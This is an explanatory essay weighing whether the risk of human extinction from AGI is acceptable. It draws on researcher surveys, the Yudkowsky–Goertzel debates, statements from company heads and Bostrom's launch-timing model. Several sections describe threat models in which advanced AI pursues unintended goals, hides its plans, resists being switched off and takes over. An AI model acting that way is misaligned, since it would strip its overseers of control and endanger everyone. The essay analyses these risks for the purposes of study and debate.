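# Whether the risk of unintended human extinction from building AGI is acceptable

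## What is being asked, and how likely do experts think extinction is?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all of that work. Several companies are trying to build both. Some of the people trying to build these systems, and many who look forward to them, say the systems might kill everyone by accident, and they disagree about whether that risk is worth taking.

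Extinction here means the death of all human beings as an unintended side effect of a project meant to do good. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future, such as a lasting loss of control to AI systems while people go on living. Researchers use the nickname p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Because the term is loose, a p(doom) of 20% could reflect mostly the risk of extinction or mostly the risk of losing control to AI, so it is useful to ask which one a person has in mind.

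The usual account of how a well-meant project could cause human extinction starts with training. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they reward it for results that score well, and it may learn to pursue something other than what they intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this misalignment and stresses that it can happen despite good intentions. If a weak system is misaligned, people can switch it off. A system much more capable than its operators could foresee being switched off, and it could pursue almost any goal more easily by staying on, holding resources and hiding its plans. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, described this route in a statement that 凤凰网 reported in Chinese (*OpenAI新董事严厉警告*, 2026). He wrote that if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence,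 most of them would probably die.

### Three questions that get run together

Whether the risk is acceptable depends on three questions: how likely extinction is, how high a probability would be tolerable, and who may decide. A forecast is an answer only to the first, and many arguments about AGI go wrong because people treat it as an answer to all three.

Suppose two researchers both put the chance of extinction from AGI at 5%. One has a parent with an incurable disease, thinks AGI would probably cure it along with most others, and points out that everyone now alive will die anyway. She would go ahead with building AGI. Her colleague multiplies 5% by eight billion people, gets 400 million expected deaths, and would stop. Better forecasting won't settle their disagreement, since they already agree on the probability. A third person could be as willing as the first to take the risk and still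 object that nobody has asked the eight billion people whether they accept it.

Such people disagree partly because they hold different ethical views about whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, we judge an act by what it does to people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone alive, but not because it prevents later people from being born. On an impersonal view, possible future lives also count, even if they never happen. The loss from extinction then includes all the present deaths and everything that would have come afterwards, which could be a far larger loss.

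### What AI researchers estimated in 2023

The 5% in the example is the median answer in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), at the time the largest survey of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran it in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading venues the year before, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each person received, at random, one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

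| Probability that... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the version of the question, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

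The middle row of the table describes a narrower event than the top row, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster. It should therefore have a lower probability, but respondents gave it a higher one. Different people answered each version, but the groups were random and large, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to picture. Given this effect of wording, the difference between 5% and 10% in these data means very little.

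About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. The respondents, whose median estimate of the risk was 5%, were almost evenly divided over what speed of progress in the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, with 38% preferring faster progress and 35% slower.

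Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will be built. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and under it almost any answer could lead to an alarming headline. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how people would die.

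Katja Grace, who led the survey, told the magazine that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers see an existential risk at all. Her fuller reply, in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, is mostly about who answered. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the result came from worried people being more likely to respond.

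That seems to answer the charge of a stacked sample, but the charge of leading questions is harder to answer. Dietterich's point about assumed machines does not apply to the headline figure, which comes from a question about "future AI advances" that assumes no particular machine. It does apply to a separate question on long-run outcomes, where the median for "extremely bad" was also 5%. A further problem is that people are bad at estimating small probabilities. In another study, members of the public gave answers nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that this effect has been found only once, and that someone who really meant 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair reply, but respondents could mean 5% without having good grounds for it.

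Grace also concedes that the question combines extinction with disempowerment, and that write-in comments suggest many respondents were thinking of disempowerment. The median answer for extinction alone would therefore be at most 5%, and may be well below that.

These survey results are now dated. The respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace's FAQ still listed its results as "coming soon".

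The nearest thing to an update is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Extinction must be less likely, since it is the most extreme such catastrophe. The panel's question leaves out a loss of control that kills no one, which the 2023 question included, so the two results can't be compared to find a trend.

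### Why experts disagree

Individual estimates range from effectively zero to 99%. Severin Field (2025) investigated why in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning, about 10% of those he emailed. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% (at most ten people) were safety researchers, largely from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a higher bar than the definition above. He asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

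| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
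| People overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

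The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off, and they think the talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, closer to a new species than to software, that will come to protect itself. The two groups disagree most about whether we can switch AI off and whether the risks are overstated. They differ little on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, so academics and engineers apparently half expect these drives but still believe we could switch the AI off.

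Field also asked when we should build AGI, with four possible answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry professionals were more divided, and some wanted rapid development. Field found little consensus within or between the groups. Respondents' answers were, however, related to their beliefs about control. Those who would build AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn it off (a mean of 3.4), while those who would never build it disagreed (1.8). Views on how likely catastrophe is and on what to do about it were therefore closely related here, although the two questions are logically separate.

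He attributes the disagreement to many sceptics not having encountered the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated.

I would not put much weight on this, because the correlation is only −0.23 and worry could easily lead people to read the safety literature, rather than the reverse.

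Field's own experiment is also evidence against it. He had each respondent read one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. None of the texts shifted opinion by a statistically significant amount.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled a Harvard audience before and after Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Unfamiliarity may well explain some scepticism, but knowing more does not move everyone's estimate in the same direction. The audience's median was already around 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers on the question from which this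 one was adapted. The audience had chosen to attend such a talk, however, and respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

### Warnings and denials in late 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, used to assume that machines more intelligent than people would be a good thing. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that we do not know how to keep it under control. His reason, which Shivaune Field (2026) quotes in *'Sock puppets'*, is that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want."

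Christiano, the main speaker, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals are in control and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen fighting the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin reports that Christiano told a podcast a week later that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions.

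These estimates are for takeover, which Christiano distinguishes from extinction. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and that even if they did not, humans would no longer determine their own future. Still, he told the audience that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) also quotes his September statement that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to "an acceptable level". That wording implies that some level of risk would be acceptable, but does not specify what it is.

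Other prominent researchers think the whole discussion is misguided. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI is already doing harm but dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

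LeCun set out his reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had voiced fears about losing control. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current systems are not smart enough to control humanity. The warnings, however, are about future systems. His other argument, which does apply to future systems, is that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate everyone. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Christiano could accept that claim, because his complaint is that the industry is not on course to have such standards.

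## What have transhumanists and AGI builders said about taking the risk?

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other limits of the human body and mind. Many transhumanists hoped for superintelligence long before anyone knew how to build it, because it could do most of the necessary research. In the late 1990s, some of them argued about superintelligence on the Extropians mailing list, where today's transhumanism began, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). The dispute over whether to risk extinction for superintelligence developed in these circles, among people who wanted much the same future.

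### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now the best-known opponent of building superintelligence, but as a teenager he wanted to hurry it along. In a review article, Goertzel (2015), *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has known him since those years, quotes the opening of Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", first written in 1996. Yudkowsky started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs as capable as people do the research, he argued, each doubling should take two years of the AIs' own time, which is less calendar time after every doubling because they think faster. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and the endless series adds up to four years. He expected this to happen around 2021, and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

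In 2000 Yudkowsky led the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The same year he visited Goertzel's company in New York to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky also showed them a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel calls this a contradiction, but it need not be one, because a person who thinks AGI will be wonderful if designed correctly and lethal otherwise has reason to work on his own design and discourage everyone else's.

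Over the following decade, Yudkowsky came to think the correct design would be harder to achieve. Someone would have to define "friendly to humans" precisely, then make sure a system kept this goal while rewriting itself into something far more intelligent than its makers. Goertzel adds that Yudkowsky became more struck by how easily people fool themselves, and began to doubt that human reasoning was good enough for the task.

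### Goertzel's answer to the "Scary Idea"

The institute had helped pay for the start of OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of director of research there. He set out his disagreement in an October 2010 blog post, which IEET, a think tank close to the transhumanist movement, also carries. He accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he rejected the stronger claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely" to end the human race. He named this claim the "Scary Idea".

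Goertzel could not find the argument for this claim written out anywhere, so he reconstructed it from four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them. The third is that once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself too quickly for anyone to stop it. The fourth is that a hard takeoff that starts from a design that is not provably friendly will very probably produce a system with no respect for humanity's right to exist. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises.

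He found the claim about random minds plausible, but wondered whether a highly intelligent mind might feel connected to other beings and so refrain from crushing them. A commenter in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), a LessWrong discussion of his essay, replied that intelligence and empathy may go together in animals only because evolution produced both, whereas nobody is building AI by natural selection.

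Goertzel made a better objection in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, his published exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. He objected that no one proposes to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, then raise it with care and bring it into society. The first premise therefore doesn't count against his own project, but the project's safety then depends heavily on whether "friendly-looking" goals are close enough to friendly ones.

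Goertzel was more confident that human values are fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. A commenter answered that those changes took generations, while an AGI might transform the world in weeks. The commenter wrote that our values are robust "in the sense that a mountain is robust to weather ...", which would not help a mountain falling into the sun. Another commenter thought Goertzel had misidentified the difficulty, which is less that values drift than that they are hard to put into a machine properly in the first place.

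Goertzel considered a hard takeoff possible but said he could not estimate the odds. He thought one very unlikely before a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. Someone in the thread replied that research into nuclear fission had been gradual too, and that understanding an atomic bomb would not have protected a physicist in Hiroshima. Goertzel had no firm opinion on whether a takeoff would end badly. He thought it would depend on features of the AGI that experiments with early systems should reveal.

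So his answers to the last two premises, on which most of the danger depends, amount to "I don't know". That is a reasonable reply to someone who claims to be nearly sure of disaster, but a much weaker reason for building AGI.

### Build early systems, then decide

Goertzel also doubted that anybody could supply the proof of safety the institute wanted. He argued that a mathematical proof applies to an idealised computer, whereas a real computer obeys physical laws that physicists may have to revise, and that nobody knows how to turn everyday ideas of safety or friendliness into a goal precise enough for a theorem. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. His own GOLEM design was a possible route to provable safety, but it needed far too much computation to be practical. He was still sceptical in May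 2024, when he published a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

One commenter in the LessWrong thread drew the opposite conclusion from the same doubts, arguing that if a proof is probably impossible, people shouldn't work on AGI at all. Another agreed that a complete proof was infeasible but still wanted developers to work towards one, since the usual practice was to publish everything and take no precautions. A third argued that too much rigour is also dangerous, because a less careful team will finish first.

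In 2010, Goertzel proposed building early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics along with their cognition. Researchers would use the results to develop a theory. Humanity would then decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check. He was asking people to accept mainly the risk of building the early systems, after which they could still pause.

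After an earlier post about Goertzel's project, OpenCog, many readers commented that they hoped it would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct tie to the institute, but others had written similar comments. He answered, half joking, that his own view was closer to the opposite: people who avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative fears are "killing my grandma", since AGI would surely help to cure diseases and extend life.

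Both accusations leave out the probabilities. Delaying AGI means more deaths if AGI would have saved lives, and fewer if the delay makes extinction less likely, so the case for delay depends on the size of the two effects. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to bring the subject into universities, tried to calculate them in 2026. Goertzel, who did not, thought humanity was on a risky course anyway and would never voluntarily halt technological progress. He concluded that "we just need to accept the risk" and develop AGI responsibly.

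### Unproven is not the same as tolerable

As Goertzel insisted, a possible disaster is not necessarily a likely one, and many of his critics had blurred the two. The best reply in the thread was that this is true but doesn't settle the matter, because the probability also has to be low enough given what we stand to lose. Even a disaster that is unproven and unlikely can be far too likely to risk.

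The commenter who made this point put numbers on it. Stopping to work on safety has a value of 0, successful AGI is worth +1, and the end of humanity is worth −1,000,000. If the chance of the end is 1%, going ahead has an expected value of

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9,999.

Even if Goertzel gives this whole picture only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise expects success, going ahead still has an expected value of about −99. With these values, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below roughly one in a million.

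The values are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the million-to-one ratio between them. Someone who expects AGI to save billions of people from ageing would pick a much smaller ratio and not put the value of waiting at zero.

Another commenter objected that this was Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and that with stakes that large, any far-fetched threat could determine what we do. The reply was that a 1% chance is not far-fetched and that things with a 1% chance happen quite often, which seems right. A harder objection to answer is that a calculation that includes a 1% chance of one disaster should also include other outcomes that are about as likely, and some of these count against waiting. For instance, careful researchers might lose their lead to careless ones, which would make extinction more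 likely.

None of this shows that an unproven risk is acceptable. To justify going ahead, Goertzel needed a reason to think the risk was small or the benefits were worth a large one, but he had said he could not estimate the odds for hard takeoffs.

He had heard this reply before and regarded it as a dodge. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, he describes a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer from the Singularity Institute, said that superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. After he answered it, she fell back, in his paraphrase, on the claim that the risk was at least not zero, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. He had had much the same exchange with several of her colleagues. It annoyed him that people so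 devoted to rationality would claim near-certainty and then, when challenged, defend a platitude.

His complaint was fair, because "almost certain" and "more than zero" are very different claims, and refusing every risk above zero would rule out almost anything. But his own decision depends on whether the risk is too high to take. It could be too high even if extinction is not almost certain, so he could not refute that claim by showing that the institute had overstated its case.

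Goertzel asked the institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser largely conceded the point. He wrote that the idea was common at the institute, that no one had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction, and that he planned to write up arguments for whatever he ended up believing. The two shared most of their hopes. They had begun by agreeing that involuntary death is bad and avoidable, and that AGI could be the best thing that ever happened to us.

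Goertzel also said he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work was "most probably going to be destructive to humanity". That puts a high burden of proof on the people who would bear the risk. If he meant this literally, a good argument for a 30% chance of extinction would not be enough.

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces a text in which Mechanize, a start-up that wants AI to take over human jobs, complains that critics accuse it of work that will destroy the world, yet offer "no standard argument to respond to".

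### How Goertzel's expectations have fared

Sixteen years later, some of what he expected has happened. AI has improved gradually in the sense he meant, model by model, and a huge number of people have used general-purpose systems, none of which has suddenly taken off. He was also right that no one would voluntarily halt the technology. The people who told him that early systems might destroy the world look mistaken so far.

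However, the years without a catastrophe cover only the period that Goertzel had called safe, so they are little evidence of what happens after it. He says a takeoff becomes a serious possibility once a system obviously matches a very intelligent human. AI systems now produce hundreds of new mathematical results, and in 2025 he expected human-level AGI around 2029 or a little sooner.

The later steps of his programme have gone less well. Researchers do study the behaviour of AI systems, but this has not produced a solid theory of AGI ethics, and competing companies, rather than humanity collectively, have made the decisions. Those companies built large language models, a different kind of system from the one he had in mind, and he thinks these lack the architecture for human-level AGI. The Scary Idea has also spread. In 2010 he was glad that only a small part of the futurist community believed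 it, and he listed Bostrom among the knowledgeable people who didn't. Five years later he reviewed a celebrated book by Bostrom and found almost all of its core ideas in Yudkowsky's work.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom hold that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, whereas Goertzel thinks certain kinds of mind naturally develop certain kinds of values. As evidence, he cites mammals, which are more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, and language models, whose behavior can be influenced by training. The mammal example is open to a reply he got in 2010, that evolution may have produced both traits. The language model example supports his view less than he suggests, because if a system's values depend on how people train it, training can presumably give an intelligent system bad values as well as good ones.

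### The same quarrel in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current technology. A reader reminded Goertzel of that condition about technology in a comment on his reply. The old Scary Idea was an objection to any AGI without a proof of safety, whereas the book objects to the methods that companies actually use. Developers produce a neural network by training it, and they cannot tell what goals it has by inspecting the result.

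The book's tone is uncompromising. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI sincerely believes its message and also thinks the public is tired of cautious wording. We can learn little from the book's headline claim about how much risk its authors would tolerate, because people who expect everyone to die don't need to decide whether a 1% chance would be acceptable.

Goertzel concedes that we cannot be certain AGI won't cause extinction, but he calls it a failure of imagination to conclude from this that "everybody dies". He proposes spreading development among thousands or millions of people, so that no single company or army sets the system's goals. A commenter had pointed out a problem with this approach in 2010: if several AIs are improving themselves at once, the least cautious one wins.

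Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist writer and politician, shares Goertzel's worry about who controls AI. He told BeInCrypto that it was "a scary thing" that only billionaires own AI. He mentions Goertzel's argument that decentralising AI may give us a kinder superintelligence, but also looks to regulation. Doing both would be hard, because a government can inspect a handful of large companies much more easily than a million volunteers.

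On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky met three old acquaintances from the Extropians list for an online debate: the philosopher Max More, Natasha Vita-More, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher long associated with Oxford. The invitation, *AI and Human Change*, presents Yudkowsky as calling for a global halt and More as favouring progress through "informed risk-taking". More calls this the proactionary principle, in contrast to the precautionary one.

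More argued that we must also count the risk of not building AGI, because ageing is killing everyone alive and AGI could help prevent it. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unofficial summary of the recording, adds that he worried only an authoritarian world regime could really stop AI development, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. He also doubted that many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people.

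Sandberg took a position between the two. He thought that nobody can prove a messy system safe, but that several layers of imperfect safeguards might be good enough. People call this the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one slice rarely line up with the holes in the next. He conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, which is a serious concession when failure means extinction, because no one would survive to improve them.

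Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that defied a ban. Mindplex's reviewer, who openly sides with the pro-AI camp, reports that Yudkowsky would count it a success if humanity survived, even if it meant a conventional war. He has not given up the transhumanist project, though. He said he had some hope for making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and it is possible to check whether they have stayed that way.

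In his view, the four disagreed about predictions, not values. This is plausible for him and More, but only because their forecasts are so far apart, and More would hardly build something he was sure would kill everyone. If both put the risk at 5%, they could still disagree about whether to go ahead, like the two researchers imagined earlier, and about how much coercion would be justified to enforce a ban.

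### Accelerationists and company heads

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in earnest what Goertzel had said in a joke about his grandmother. He wrote that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. He listed "existential risk" among the ideas that he thinks demoralise society. "Effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible, argue along similar lines, and some of them would welcome machines as humanity's successors. The argument about saving lives works only if the risk is negligible, because with a real chance of extinction, going faster can also kill people who would otherwise have lived.

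Some heads of AI companies take the risk of extinction seriously but are building AGI anyway. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that there was a 10% or 20% chance of AI ending humanity, but that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2023 that the best case was almost too good to imagine and that the worst was "lights out for all of us". In May 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He gave no probability on either occasion. Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies partly on a different argument, that others would build AGI if his company did not.

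| Who | Risk they would tolerate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No figure; want a halt to superintelligence built with current methods | Expect it to kill everyone |
| Goertzel | No figure; would stop if shown that his work would "most probably" be destructive | AGI could cure disease, and early systems can teach us how to make it safe |
| More | No figure; informed risk-taking | Ageing kills everyone, and a ban would need authoritarian control |
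| Sandberg | No figure; approximate safety | Several imperfect safeguards may be enough |
| Istvan | No figure; wants regulation | Billionaires control AI |
| Andreessen | Rejects existential risk as a reason to slow down | Delay costs lives |
| Musk | 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity | A good outcome is more likely |
| Altman | No figure | The best case is almost too good to imagine |

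## Is the gamble worth it for people alive today?

Goertzel and Andreessen both argued that delaying AGI causes more deaths, but neither worked out how large a risk of extinction would be justified to prevent them. Nick Bostrom tried to in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026). He asks when to launch superintelligence if all that counts is how long and how well people now alive can expect to live. He sets aside the value of future generations, which was central to much of his earlier work, and "arcane" considerations such as whether we live in a simulation.

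### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Opponents of AGI often compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom cites a 2023 Nautilus article in which Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy called superintelligence riskier than the game, and 2024 remarks in Geneva by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He thinks the comparison is misleading because a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, while everyone alive today is in danger even without AGI. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient has perhaps several months to live, and the danger grows a little every day. The operation may kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon and hope to live that long.

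The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Whether the daily deaths justify hurrying depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If AGI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would lose as many present lives, on average, as an extra 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. A year of safety work would therefore save more people than it lost if it cut the risk from 10% to 8%, but not if it cut the risk from 2% to 1.6%.

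### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

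(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version uses the hazard rate, a person's probability of dying per year, which is m0 before AGI and m1 after it. Quality of life is q0 before and q1 after. Launching AGI is better than never launching it if the extinction risk x is less than 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0). Doubling the quality of life after AGI raises this limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%. The limit depends much more on how many years AGI would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%, or 67% with quality of life doubled.

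In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader called the 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to illustrate that life expectancy, being an average, can rise even when AI is very dangerous. That is correct, but he had seen some of AI's opponents claim or imply the opposite.

But an average doesn't show how many people benefit. Another reader asked why everyone would get the treatments, and pointed out that if only the world's 3,000 billionaires did, average life expectancy would hardly move from 40. If a tenth of humanity got them, the average would be 176 years and the model would favour launching at any risk up to 77%, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain no extra years.

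### When to launch

Few people who want to wait want to wait forever. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, Bostrom notes, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. His second model therefore lets the launch date vary. Before launch people die at a yearly hazard of m0 = 1/40, and after a successful launch at m1 = 1/1,400. Safety research lowers the probability that a launch kills everyone from p0 today to p0·e^(−rt) after t years, where r is the speed of progress. A person's expected remaining years are then

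E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

The first part is life before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

To find the best date, imagine that the risk now stands at p and ask whether to wait a little longer. Per year of waiting, the risk falls by rp. People also get some more ordinary life, which counts as m1 when we measure everything against the 1,400-year prize. The cost is a chance m0 of dying before the launch and so losing a long life that they had a 1 − p chance of getting. The gains and the cost are equal when

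rp + m1 = m0(1 − p), which gives p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

So the rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The date on which that happens is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

and if the risk is already below the threshold, the model says to launch at once.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 20% a year. Then r = −ln(0.8) ≈ 0.223, the threshold is 0.0243/0.248 ≈ 9.8%, and the risk takes about 7.3 years to fall that far. Launching today would give people 700 expected years of life. Waiting 7.3 years would give them about 1,060, even though a sixth of them would die during the wait. After 20 years the risk would be 0.6%, but four in ten people would have died and the average would fall to about 860 years.

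If the risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the speed of progress is the same, then the risk is below the threshold from the start and the optimal delay in the model is zero.

The table gives Bostrom's best waits for other cases and the threshold for each speed of progress. The 31.4-year entry corrects a misprint that a LessWrong reader found by rerunning the model.

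| Risk falls each year by | Launch once risk is down to | 5% risk today | 20% today | 50% today | 80% today | 95% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
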